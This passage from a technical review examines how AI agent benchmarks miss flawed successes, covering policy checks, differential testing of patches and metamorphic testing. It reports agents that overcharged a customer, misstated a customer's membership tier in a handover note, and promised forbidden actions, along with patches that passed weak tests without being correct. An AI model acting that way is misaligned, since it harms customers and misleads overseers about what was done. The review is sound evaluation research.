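| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

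Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, and pass^4 fell to between 2% and 24%. The gate also changed the ranking. Mistral scores 68% to Kimi's 61% on the ordinary retail measure, but 16% to Kimi's 27% once the gate applies.

Some of the breaches are serious. In one run, a customer wanted to upgrade from basic economy to economy. The agent, running on Mistral, quoted a difference of $69 without looking up the fare. The customer agreed to pay $69, but the agent then charged $209 to the customer's gift card. The run passed because the final database was exactly what the benchmark expected. In another run, GPT-5 read in a customer's profile that she was a regular member, but its handover note to a human described her as a Gold member because she had said she was one.

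But the gate treats every breach alike, so a wrong statement about free bags counts as much as an unauthorised charge. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting breaches by risk.

They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had labelled corrupt and confirmed 124 of them, so false alarms added little to the rates, at least in the airline tasks. Because this check covered only runs the judge had flagged, it could not show how many breaches the judge missed.

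Reading the transcripts exposed flaws in the benchmark as well. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a ticket that the policy does not allow anyone to cancel or change. GPT-5 refused to do either and offered a new booking for $186, which the policy permits. The simulated customer accepted, but included the marker that ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the booking. The run passed because the database had not changed, and it would have failed if the agent had made the booking.

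Cao and colleagues identify three problems here. First, the task's designer did not foresee a legitimate alternative. Second, the task's written assertions would have accepted the new booking, but the database comparison would have rejected it. Third, the simulator could cut the agent off before it acted, so some apparent execution failures were caused by the simulator. They attribute four of the 14 execution failures in Mistral's airline runs to this.

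The same flaw can let a bad agent pass. In another run of this task, Mistral invented a replacement flight and promised the forbidden cancellation and a $100 certificate. The customer accepted, but the conversation ended before the agent could act, so the run passed.

### Near misses

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) checks something much narrower, whether the agent had the information it needed before it changed the database. One example is almost the same as the cancelled booking, except that the customer says the booking was made that morning and the agent cancels it without checking the date. In a similar example from a clinic, a patient claims to be a Gold member, which affects the price of an appointment, and virtually all agents accept the claim without checking it.

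Their method starts with ToolGuard, an existing system that turns a written policy into code for checking each proposed action. For every tool call that changed the database, the method works as follows:

1. It runs the checking code for that call and notes which information the code has to look up.
2. It searches the earlier part of the trajectory for the same look-up, or for another that would have supplied the same information.
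3. If it finds neither, it records a near miss.

The second step avoids a problem with the order rule above, which would fail an agent that had already seen the ticket class in a list of the customer's reservations.

Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on a corrected version of the τ²-bench airline tasks, running each of the 50 tasks four times. Among successful runs in which the agent changed the database, 8 to 17% contained a near miss, depending on the model. To check the method, one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all the labels, but one written by GPT-5.1-Codex often missed look-ups. The method does not check whether the agent obtained the customer's confirmation or told the customer the truth.

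### Why the rates differ

Comparing these percentages directly or averaging them would be a mistake. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a system for blocking forbidden tool calls, reports one more figure from τ²-bench.

| Source | What counts as a breach | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and colleagues | A database change without the necessary information | Successful airline runs that changed the database | 8–17% |
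| *LEANGUARD* | A policy violation, according to a judge | All runs, successful or not | 9.7% |
| He and colleagues | A breach of any formal rule about tool calls | Completed airline tasks | 19–48% |
| Cao and colleagues | A failure on any of six conditions, including false statements | Successful airline and retail runs | 27–78% |

The choice of denominator alone can change a rate severalfold. Suppose 100 runs pass. The agent correctly refuses a request in 50 of them and makes three database changes in each of the other 50. If six runs each contain one uninformed change, the rate is 12% of the runs with changes, 6% of all passing runs, or 4% of changes. Refusals are common in practice, and *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 24 among the 50 airline tasks. It also adopts the near-miss definition but divides by the number of changes. Im cites the 8 to 17% range as a share of state-changing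 calls, but Rabinovich and colleagues report it as a share of runs.

Cao and colleagues also use a stricter test, failing a run that breaches any of six conditions. The extra conditions caught many errors, so their rate would be higher than that of Rabinovich and colleagues even on identical runs. False statements about the policy or the data, none of which would count as a near miss, account for about 35% of the errors in GPT-5's corrupt airline runs, 55% in Mistral's and 65% in Kimi's. The studies also used different models and different versions of the benchmark.

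The near-miss rate comes closest to measuring lucky success, because it counts runs whose correct result depended on facts that the agent had not checked. Many corrupt successes instead involve a bad outcome that the benchmark did not grade, such as a customer expecting to leave at 5 pm but leaving at 11 pm.

### What rules miss

Rules cover only the requirements that somebody wrote down. He et al. spent a few hours per benchmark drafting rules with a language model and checking them by hand, but they still had to correct some rules and add missing ones when they later audited the results. They report 100% conformance for agents running under their system, but the system blocks any call that breaks a rule, and they measure conformance with the same rules. The figure therefore shows that the blocking works, but not whether the rules capture the whole policy. AgentPex, the tool presented in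 *Willful Disobedience*, saves labour by extracting rules automatically from the agent's instructions, but it cannot recover a requirement that the instructions omit.

Sometimes the trajectory does not contain the relevant fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files is a planning document that only human resources and management may see, but nothing in its name or in the tool's response indicates this. Across 60 such cases, five models each committed the violation in 54 to 59. The agent could hardly have known that the file was restricted, and an evaluator with only the trajectory could not know either. A checker with access to the organisation's records of access permissions judged 93% of runs correctly, compared with 69% for one that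 looked only at content.

Other rules concern events that appear in the trajectory but that simple code cannot recognise, such as whether the customer confirmed the booking or the agent offered insurance. Kang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the airline requirements are procedural rules of this sort, which often depend on the conversation. They tested a language model that approves or blocks each database change. When they removed the conversation from its input, the agent completed none of the 104 runs that required a change, because the checker could no longer distinguish legitimate changes from forbidden ones. A language model can read the conversation, but some of its verdicts are wrong.

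### When a rule forbids a legitimate route

A rule can also be too strict. When Kang and colleagues used ToolGuard to block actions during a run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became worse at the 26 airline tasks that require a database change. The share it passed in all four runs fell from 50% to 19%. The share for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 23% to 12%, and GPT-5.4's stayed at 19%. Kang and colleagues blame the guard for blocking legitimate changes. A rule with the same fault, used only to score finished runs, would label good runs as corrupt.

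The risk grows as a rule gets closer to prescribing a whole sequence of actions. He et al. describe a strict mode of their system that allows only the next step of an approved plan. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, the strict mode blocks the harmless look-up. Their ordinary mode allows it because no rule forbids it. A rule about what must happen before a cancellation leaves the agent free to do everything else in its own way.

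Whether an extra step matters can depend on the organisation. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which presents a testing tool for agents, gives the example of an agent that answers correctly but searches a product catalogue before fetching the right entry, although its instructions allow only a direct fetch. The extra search might be trivial, or it might cost money or expose data, and the tool lets the workflow's owner decide whether it matters. If the policy is ambiguous, two careful people may write different rules from it.

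An easy way to find some of the bad rules is to apply them to the benchmark's own reference solutions, which should break none. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports such a test on the τ²-bench airline tasks, where a set of rules blocked none of the 49 database changes in the reference solutions. However, each reference solution shows only one way to complete its task, so a rule can pass this test and still reject a sound alternative that the designer did not think of. Someone therefore also has to read a sample of the successful runs that break the rule.

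## Differential testing: comparing solutions and comparing runs

In differential testing, the evaluator gives the same input to two systems and investigates any difference in their behaviour. Unlike rules, this method doesn't require anyone to list the possible mistakes in advance. For programming agents, the usual version compares an agent's patch with the developers' own fix. A newer version compares whole runs to find those that passed in a disorderly or unusual way.

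### A second program as the oracle

Davis and Weyuker proposed the idea in 1981 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. Someone writes a second program to the same specification, and the tester runs both on the same inputs. The second program is called a pseudo-oracle because it stands in for an oracle but can be wrong too.

A pseudo-oracle can be very simple if it doesn't need to be fast. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a fast multiplication routine, which a tester can check against ordinary multiplication on random pairs of numbers without working out any answers by hand.

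In 1998 William McKeeman described how the computer maker DIGITAL used this approach to test compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run. A generator produced many test programs, and several compilers translated each one. If the results differed, or if a compiler crashed or never finished, the tester had a possible bug to investigate. McKeeman called this differential testing. The two systems can also be versions of the same program. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes this practice at Google.

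An invented example shows what comparing two programs can and can't reveal. Two programmers each implement the airline's rule allowing cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Program A checks whether the booking and the request have the same date. Program B subtracts one clock time from the other.

| Booked | Cancellation requested | Program A | Program B | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
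| Monday 10:00, London | Monday 15:00, London | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Monday 22:00, London | Tuesday 09:00, London | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Tuesday 01:00, Tokyo | Tuesday 20:00, London | Allow | Allow | Refuse, because 28 hours have passed (in winter) |

The programs give different answers to the second request, so the tester knows that something is wrong, but someone has to check the rule to find out which program is at fault. On the third request, both programs ignore the time difference between Tokyo and London and give the same wrong answer, so the tester doesn't notice the error.

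A difference isn't always an error either. The C language leaves some behaviour unspecified, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so two correct compilers can produce different results.

### Programs that fail alike

A comparison misses an error in program A only if program B gives the same wrong output. The share of A's errors that it misses is therefore

$$P(B \text{ gives the same wrong output} \mid A \text{ is wrong}).$$

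If each program fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, this share is at most 1%. Differential testing relies on the share being small.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment that they published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so that independent failures would have produced. The students had worked separately and still tended to go wrong in the same places. (Differential testing can catch a joint failure if the two wrong outputs differ, so these figures don't show how many errors a comparison would have missed.)

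There is more reason to worry about agents, because two agents may run on the same model, or on models trained on much of the same text, and they read the same task description. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches leave out the conversion and pass anyway, because the benchmark's test uses only passwords that are already text. These patches came from the 30 leading agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which ran on models from several companies. Comparing any two of the 25 would not have exposed the missing conversion. The models may not fully explain the omission, since a short task description can lead different readers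 to overlook the same detail.

An agent that checks its patch with its own tests has a similar problem, because the tests can repeat the misunderstanding behind the patch. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 449 tasks in which models wrote both the patches and the tests. Among patches that passed the generated tests, the benchmark's hidden tests rejected 50 of 229 (22%) from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 (33%) from GPT-4o. When the models revised their patches in response to the generated tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share rejected by the hidden tests rose to 26% for Claude and 36% for GPT-4o.

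### PatchDiff: comparing a patch with the developers' fix

Every SWE-bench task comes with the fix that the project's developers wrote, which can serve as a pseudo-oracle. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used these fixes to examine 877 patches that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified. All 877 had passed the benchmark's tests.

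Wang and colleagues started with a simpler check, running all of each project's test files. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so it can miss a patch that breaks something other files test. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed the full set of tests.

They then built a tool, PatchDiff, to find errors that the developers' tests might also miss. It searches for a test on which the agent's patch and the developers' fix behave differently:

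1. PatchDiff runs the project's tests with each patch in place and records which functions call which. It uses this record to choose up to ten functions that the developers already test directly and that contain or eventually call the changed code.
2. A language model, GPT-4o mini, receives one of these functions, both patches and the relevant surrounding code. It writes ten test files, each meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other.
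3. If tests in a file fail with both patches, the model gets up to two attempts to repair them so that they pass with the developers' fix.
4. PatchDiff discards tests that exercise functions other than the chosen ones, and runs the rest 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

One task concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point in the plane caused an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point had none. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. One agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error and passed the tests. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version correctly rejects this point, but the agent's version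 accepts it.

PatchDiff flagged 260 of the 877 patches (30%), including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests. Wang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose test generators on 133 of the patches. PatchDiff found differences in 56 of these, while the generators found none, partly because they often failed to produce any tests for these projects.

A flagged patch behaves differently from the developers' fix but isn't necessarily wrong, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand.

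| Verdict | Patches | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 | The patch broke an existing feature (11) or fixed only some of the cases in the issue (6) |
| Correct | 4 | The developers' fix included an unrelated change (2), or the test used an input that the program need not handle (2) |
| Uncertain | 51 | The issue doesn't say which behaviour is right |

The uncertain patches are the largest group, and more testing would not settle them because the requirement itself is missing. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure to a file in a certain way. An agent's patch fixed the crash by dropping the figure's link to its drawing surface, so the link is empty when the user loads the figure again. With the developers' fix, the link still works after loading. Some users might need the link, but the only requirement in the issue is to stop the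 crash. A grader that treated every difference between the two fixes as an error would fail the agent's patch over a requirement that was never stated.

The overall error rate also depends heavily on how many of the uncertain patches are wrong. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the 877 patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by just over six percentage points. Their estimate counts only the clearly incorrect patches, scaled up from the sample, and those that failed the developers' tests without being flagged. If every uncertain patch were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Neither figure includes wrong patches that all the tests missed.

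Differences have been easier to resolve in some older benchmarks. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe a study of patches for Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, in which generated tests contradicted the labels of 16 of 257 patches that people had judged correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of those labels were wrong and six were right, so a comparison can correct human judgements but can also wrongly contradict them.

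### UTBoost and SWE-ABS: adding tests to the benchmark

A test that exposes one wrong patch can also catch later patches with the same error. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks and ran them on both the developers' fixes and the agents' patches. Two of the researchers reviewed by hand the cases where the results differed. In SWE-bench Verified, they found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 were wrong.

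They also found that SWE-bench's grader, which reads test results from a log, sometimes mistook a comment for the name of a test. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches, two of them already among the 92, which brought the total for Verified to 169. A further 176 came from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection that shares some tasks with Verified.

SWE-ABS, the source of the Django example, uses GPT-5 to write tests for the code around the developers' fix. GPT-5 then writes plausible but wrong versions of the fix and adds tests to reject any that still pass. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (20%) that had passed the original tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

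Stricter tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests that depended on details of the developers' own fix. They corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. They then examined 100 of the rejected patches and assigned a type of error to each, most often faulty logic (47) or an incomplete fix (35). They had no category for uncertain cases, although two thirds of the differences Wang and colleagues inspected were uncertain. Some of the 2,184 patches may therefore have failed over behaviour the issue left open.

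PatchDiff, UTBoost and SWE-ABS all find false passes, but they examine only the patch, so they can't identify a flawed process behind a correct one. PatchDiff skips any patch identical to the developers' fix, whether the agent diagnosed the bug or found the fix after 30 blind attempts.

### AgentLens: comparing a run with other passing runs

AgentLens, a system that Sahoo and colleagues published in May 2026, scores a run by comparing it with other passing runs of the same task. They collected 2,614 runs of OpenHands, a programming agent, using eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Forty-seven of the tasks had at least five passing runs, which they considered enough for a comparison. These 47 tasks had 1,136 passing runs and 679 failing ones.

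AgentLens first uses fixed rules to label each step as exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing), verification (testing and checking) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The same tool can belong to different stages. For example, reading a file is usually exploration, but it counts as verification if the agent has already edited that file. To check the rules, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps and reached a consensus on 192 of them. The rules' labels matched that consensus 94% of the time.

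AgentLens then merges five passing runs of the task into a reference graph. Equivalent steps become a single point in the graph, even if the agents used different search tools or read slightly different parts of a file. The graph branches where the runs take different approaches. For example, if two agents find and read the same function, but one edits it and the other edits the code that calls it, the graph has a shared beginning and two branches. AgentLens never scores a run against a graph that includes that run.

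The quality score combines six measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$q = 0.25\,C + 0.25\,H + 0.18\,S + 0.12\,W + 0.10\,A + 0.10\,O$$

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $C$, coverage | How much of the best-matching path through the graph the run covers |
| $H$, coherence | How steadily the run moves forward through the stages |
| $S$, stage completeness | How many of the reference's stages the run matches at least once |
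| $W$, workflow similarity | How closely the order of the stages matches the reference |
| $A$, alignment | Whether the run takes the same steps as the reference in roughly the same order |
| $O$, outcome | 100 if the run passed, 0 if it failed |

Coherence falls when the agent goes back to an earlier stage or repeats a failed action without learning anything new. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

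$$H = 100 \times \frac{f}{f+b} \times \left(1 - \frac{r}{t}\right),$$

where $f$ is the number of forward moves between stages, $b$ the number of backward moves, $r$ the number of blind retries and $t$ the number of all moves from one step to the next. A run with ten moves, of which four go forward and one goes back, and with two blind retries, gets $100 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 64$.

A passing run with a score of 70 or more is Ideal, one with at least 47 but below 70 is Solid, and one below 47 is a Lucky Pass. Every passing run gets ten points for its outcome, so a Lucky Pass gets fewer than 37 of the other 90 points.

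Two passing runs of a task from Requests, a library for sending web requests, show the difference. GPT-4o found the faulty line, corrected it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed the change. It scored 88. Claude Opus 4.6 took four steps, made a targeted edit and stopped without testing it. It scored 33.

### How often Lucky Passes occurred, and why

Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) Solid and 122 (10.7%) Lucky. The share varied greatly between models.

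| Model | Lucky share of passing runs | Pass rate (rank) | Mean quality of passing runs (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) |
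| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) |

Every model ranks differently by pass rate and by quality. GPT-4o moves the furthest, from eighth to third. Because the quality score covers only passing runs, a weak model could do well on it by passing only the easy tasks. To check for this, Sahoo and colleagues ranked the models again on the 22 tasks that all eight had solved at least once, and the order by quality was the same.

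Decision rules sort the Lucky Passes into five categories using the same automatic measurements as the rest of the system, such as a run's number of steps, waste and missing stages.

| Category | Runs | Mean number of steps | Mean wasted steps | Runs with no verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and Unverified | 19 | 3.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Brute-Force Convergence | 42 | 35.6 | 19.6 | 40% |
| Incomplete Implementation | 41 | 12.1 | 1.2 | 44% |
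| Excessive Exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 3.2 | 20% |
| Divergent-but-Valid | 15 | 15.5 | 0.7 | 13% |

The mix of categories differs by model. Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal runs, in which the agent makes a quick fix and never tests it. GPT-4.1 produced 18 of the 42 brute-force runs and all five with excessive exploration. In one of those five, it made a one-line fix in Django and ran the tests successfully at step 43, then spent 57 more steps reading the same directories. The two Codex models produced most of the incomplete fixes.

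These differences matter to a developer even if none of the runs was lucky in the strict sense. An average brute-force run used about 25 times as many tokens as an average minimal one, which a pass rate doesn't show. But efficiency is a poor guide to soundness, because the category that used the fewest tokens is also the one in which no run tested its fix.

### Are Lucky Passes lucky successes?

AgentLens measures how far a run departs from other passing runs and from an orderly sequence of stages. It does not test whether the agent's process would also work in closely similar cases. There are several reasons to doubt that a low score identifies the lucky successes.

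The reference runs may be lucky too. For 30 of the 47 tasks, the passing runs available for the graph included at least one Lucky Pass. Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the graphs without them, and the Lucky share rose from 8.3% to 9.2% while the order of the models stayed the same. The starting figure is 8.3% rather than the 10.7% in the main results because these checks used newly built graphs. This suggests that the Lucky Passes in the graphs made little difference, but the test removes only runs already marked down in scoring. A flawed run that looks orderly stays in the graph, and so does a bad habit that most agents share.

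Knight and Leveson's result matters here because runs by the same model are especially likely to share habits. Leaving out the scored model's own runs lowered the quality scores of seven of the eight models. The average change was about two points, and the ranking stayed broadly the same. Including a model's own runs therefore generally raised its score a little, but not enough to explain the large differences between models. The check can't detect habits that all eight models share.

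The cutoff of 47 has a weaker basis. Sahoo and colleagues took it from a pilot set of 278 runs on ten other tasks, where a score of 46.4 best separated passing runs from failing ones. A Lucky Pass is roughly a passing run that scores like a failing one. A low score does not directly show that the process was unsound, since a run can fail through one small slip in otherwise careful work. The cutoff also comes from a different formula, which weights the measures differently and gives no points for passing. Sahoo and colleagues kept the cutoff fixed in the main experiment. Their other checks varied how similar two steps must be to count as equivalent, which changed neither the Lucky share nor the order of the models. The 10.7% still depends on the cutoff, and many passing runs score only a little above it.

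Some evidence suggests that the score measures more than resemblance. The pilot formula ranks a passing run above a failing one about 77% of the time on the main set of runs. About half of the passing runs also took an unusual but coherent route, and most of these still count as Solid. But a score that partly predicts passing may not be good at telling sound passes from unsound ones.

Untidy work can be perfectly sound, and the measurements of waste bear this out.

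| Type of waste | Share of Ideal runs | Share of Lucky runs |
|---|---|---|
| Going back and redoing work | 47.6% | 18.0% |
| Blind retries | 44.5% | 39.3% |
| Redundant steps | 57.2% | 24.6% |
| Unnecessary exploration | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| Repeating cycles of steps | 41.5% | 15.6% |

Every type of waste is more common in the Ideal runs, likely in part because many Lucky runs are too short to contain much waste, while thorough runs are long. Blind retries waste more steps when they occur in a Lucky run, 11.4 compared with 2.7 in an Ideal one. Overall, runs seem to get low scores more for leaving out parts of the usual process than for being messy. These omissions don't always matter. An agent that reads the right function, sees an obvious mistake and corrects it may not need a test to be right, and may do just as well on the next bug of that kind.

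The Divergent-but-Valid runs show the opposite error. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, then fixed it and tested the fix in 14 steps. It scored 37 because its approach had little in common with the reference runs. When Sahoo and colleagues excluded this category, the overall Lucky share fell from 10.7% to 9.4%, and the order of the models by Lucky share did not change. Excluding it removes the plainest false alarms, but the category consists of whatever remains after the other four rules, so it may not include every false alarm.

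Some Lucky Passes may not be successes. The Requests task accounts for 16 of the 122. In one passing run of this task, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library's code. A SWE-bench task has at least one test that fails until somebody fixes the code, so this run should not have passed. Either the record of the run is incomplete or the pass was a mistake, and neither would make the run a correct result reached by luck.

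People checked the stage labels but not the verdicts. Wang and colleagues treated each flagged patch as suspect, read a sample, and could not tell whether most of the sampled patches were correct. Reading the 122 Lucky Passes in a similar way, and allowing some to be marked uncertain, would show how many were unsound. Until someone does this, the 10.7% is best read as the share of passing runs that deserve a closer look.

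The cancelled booking shows when comparing runs would help. Suppose five agents handle the request, and four look up the booking before cancelling it. The fifth run stands out, and anyone who reads it will see the problem at once. If none of the five looks up the booking, the reference graph contains no look-up either, and a careful sixth run could lose points for its extra step. Either way, the evaluator has to change the ticket and run the agents again to find out what they would do with a month-old economy ticket.

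## Metamorphic relations: what they are and what they can show

Metamorphic testing runs one system on two or more related inputs and checks whether the results are consistent. The tester doesn't need to know the right result for any of them. For example, the two airline programs that ignored time zones both allowed a cancellation 28 hours after booking, so comparing them didn't reveal the error. Suppose the tester now rewrites the booking time, Tuesday 01:00 in Tokyo, as the same moment in London, Monday 16:00. This cannot affect whether 24 hours have passed, yet both programs now refuse the cancellation. Each program has allowed and refused the same cancellation, so one of its two results must be wrong.

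The original input is the source case, and the input the tester derives from it is the follow-up case. A metamorphic relation is a property that must hold between the results of the two cases, such as "the same moment expressed in another time zone gives the same answer".

### Starting from tests that passed

The method comes from a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), *Metamorphic Testing*. Testers usually investigate the tests that fail and set aside those that pass. The report proposes assuming that the program contains a bug even when it passes a test, and deriving new tests from that test to expose the bug.

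One example is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by checking the middle entry and then continuing in the half that could contain the number. The faulty version skips one entry too many when it moves to the right. When it searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it checks 15, wrongly skips 18, and finds 25 in position 6. This is strong coincidental correctness, because the program searched the wrong part of the list and still returned the right answer. The follow-up cases search for 25's neighbours, 18 and 40, which should be in positions 5 and 7, but the program finds neither.

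Before the 1998 report, numerical programmers were already checking their results against mathematical identities. In *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) credit that report with extending the idea to any kind of relation, including inequalities. According to their survey, the method had found about 295 real faults in 36 programs by late 2015. One line of work on compilers found 147 confirmed bugs by removing code that a program never reached on a given input, then checking that the compiled program still behaved the same way on that input.

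### Definition and procedure

Let $f(x)$ be the correct result for input $x$. A metamorphic relation for two inputs has the form

$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_{\text{out}}(f(x_1), f(x_2)).$$

$R_{\text{in}}$ describes how the follow-up input differs from the source input, and $R_{\text{out}}$ describes what must then be true of the two correct results. Some relations need more than two inputs. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of matrix multiplication, where $A \times B + A \times C$ must equal $A \times (B + C)$, so a test needs two source cases and one follow-up.

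The sine function is the standard illustration. Few people know the sine of 12 (in radians), but $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$ for every $x$. To test a program $P$ with this relation, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a source case, perhaps at random, such as $x_1 = 12$.
2. Derive the follow-up case, $x_2 = \pi - 12 \approx -8.8584$.
3. Run $P$ on both inputs.
4. Compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. If $P$ returns −0.5366 and −0.5301, the relation is broken and the program has a fault.

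A computer can repeat these steps on millions of random inputs without a table of correct values. But a program that always returns 0 also satisfies the relation on every input, and it satisfies $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$ too, because 0 is its own negative. It fails a different relation, $\sin^2(x) + \sin^2(\pi/2 - x) = 1$, because $0 + 0$ is not 1.

| What the faulty program returns | $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$ | $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$ | $\sin^2(x) + \sin^2(\pi/2 - x) = 1$ |
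|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Holds | Holds | Broken |
| Twice the sine | Holds | Holds | Broken |
| The cosine | Broken | Broken | Holds |
| The sine with the wrong sign | Holds | Holds | Holds |

In the cosine row, the last relation misses an error that both of the others catch, so it is not simply stricter than they are. The program with the wrong sign passes all three relations on every input, but checking a single known value, $\sin(\pi/2) = 1$, catches the error.

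### What a broken or satisfied relation proves

*Datamorphic Testing* (2019) defines a metamorphic relation as one that holds if the program is correct on the inputs. So if the relation is broken, at least one result is wrong, though the relation alone doesn't show which. If the tester already knows that the source result is right, the error must be in the follow-up. In agent benchmarks, the tester often knows this because the grader has already checked the end state of the source case.

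A satisfied relation does not by itself prove that the results are right. If the relation requires equal results and each input has only one right answer, either both results are right or both are wrong in the same way. Differential testing has the same limit, but a metamorphic test compares the system with itself. A program that applies a 48-hour limit instead of a 24-hour one will make the same mistake in London time and in Tokyo time, so the comparison can't reveal it.

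The argument also depends on the relation being necessary. *GenMorph* (2023), which describes a system for generating relations automatically, defines a false positive as a broken relation between two correct results. Whether this can happen may depend on a detail as small as the program's type of output. Suppose a tester changes the film review "The movie was great" to "The movie was superb". A program that labels reviews as positive, neutral or negative should give both the same label. But a program that scores how positive a review is may rightly give the second a higher score, and a relation that requires equal scores would then produce a false positive.

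A program with random behaviour can violate a metamorphic relation by chance. Suppose a language model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, however the question is worded. Two independent answers, one to each of two wordings, will then disagree 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$). When they disagree, one of the two answers must be wrong, but the change of wording didn't cause the error. To find out whether the wording matters, the tester has to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often each result occurs. Segura and colleagues describe a statistical form of metamorphic testing that does this for programs with random behaviour.

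### Relations that require the same result or a different one

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026), a column for *IEEE Computer*, describes metamorphic testing as working out how the outputs should change, or stay the same, after a systematic change to the input. These two types of relation catch different errors.

A same-result relation can catch a system that reacts to something irrelevant, such as the time zone used to record a booking time, but not one that ignores something relevant. Any program whose answer never varies, such as one that allows every cancellation, passes every same-result relation.

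A changed-result relation can catch this. For the 24-hour rule, moving the booking time 25 hours earlier must turn "allow" into "refuse". The program that always allows cancellation breaks this relation every time. The program with the 48-hour limit breaks it whenever the original booking is less than 23 hours old, because the altered booking is then still less than 48 hours old. (The careless airline agent likewise satisfies any relation that leaves the ticket eligible.)

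How precisely the relation specifies the change also matters. Suppose a program has the rule backwards, refusing early requests and allowing late ones. It satisfies a relation that requires only that the two answers differ, but violates one that forbids a refusal from turning into permission when the booking is older. Segura and colleagues call a relation tight if random results are unlikely to satisfy it. "The results are equal" is usually much tighter than "the results are different", which almost any two random numbers satisfy.

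Inequalities fall between these extremes. Adding a keyword to a web search should not increase the number of results. In the survey's example, a search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and one for "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380. This relation would catch a search engine that treated the extra word as an alternative instead of a restriction, but not one that dropped half the results from both searches.

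### How close a few relations come to a full oracle

*How Effectively Does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) measured how well relations replace an oracle. The researchers planted 4,733 small faults, one at a time, in five Java programs with well-defined tasks. University students new to metamorphic testing received three hours of training, then each worked alone for 90 minutes per program to write as many relations as possible. After the trainers discarded the few invalid ones, 99 distinct relations remained.

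Liu and colleagues compared these relations with two kinds of random testing. One had no oracle and noticed a fault only if the program crashed. The other had a full oracle, because it could compare each result with that of the correct program. All three methods used up to 1,000 test inputs. The measure of success was

$$M = \frac{n_{\text{relations}} - n_{\text{crash}}}{n_{\text{oracle}} - n_{\text{crash}}},$$

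where each $n$ is the number of faults that a method found. If crashes reveal 300 faults, the oracle reveals 650 and the relations reveal 615, then $M = 315/350 = 0.9$, so the relations close 90% of the gap.

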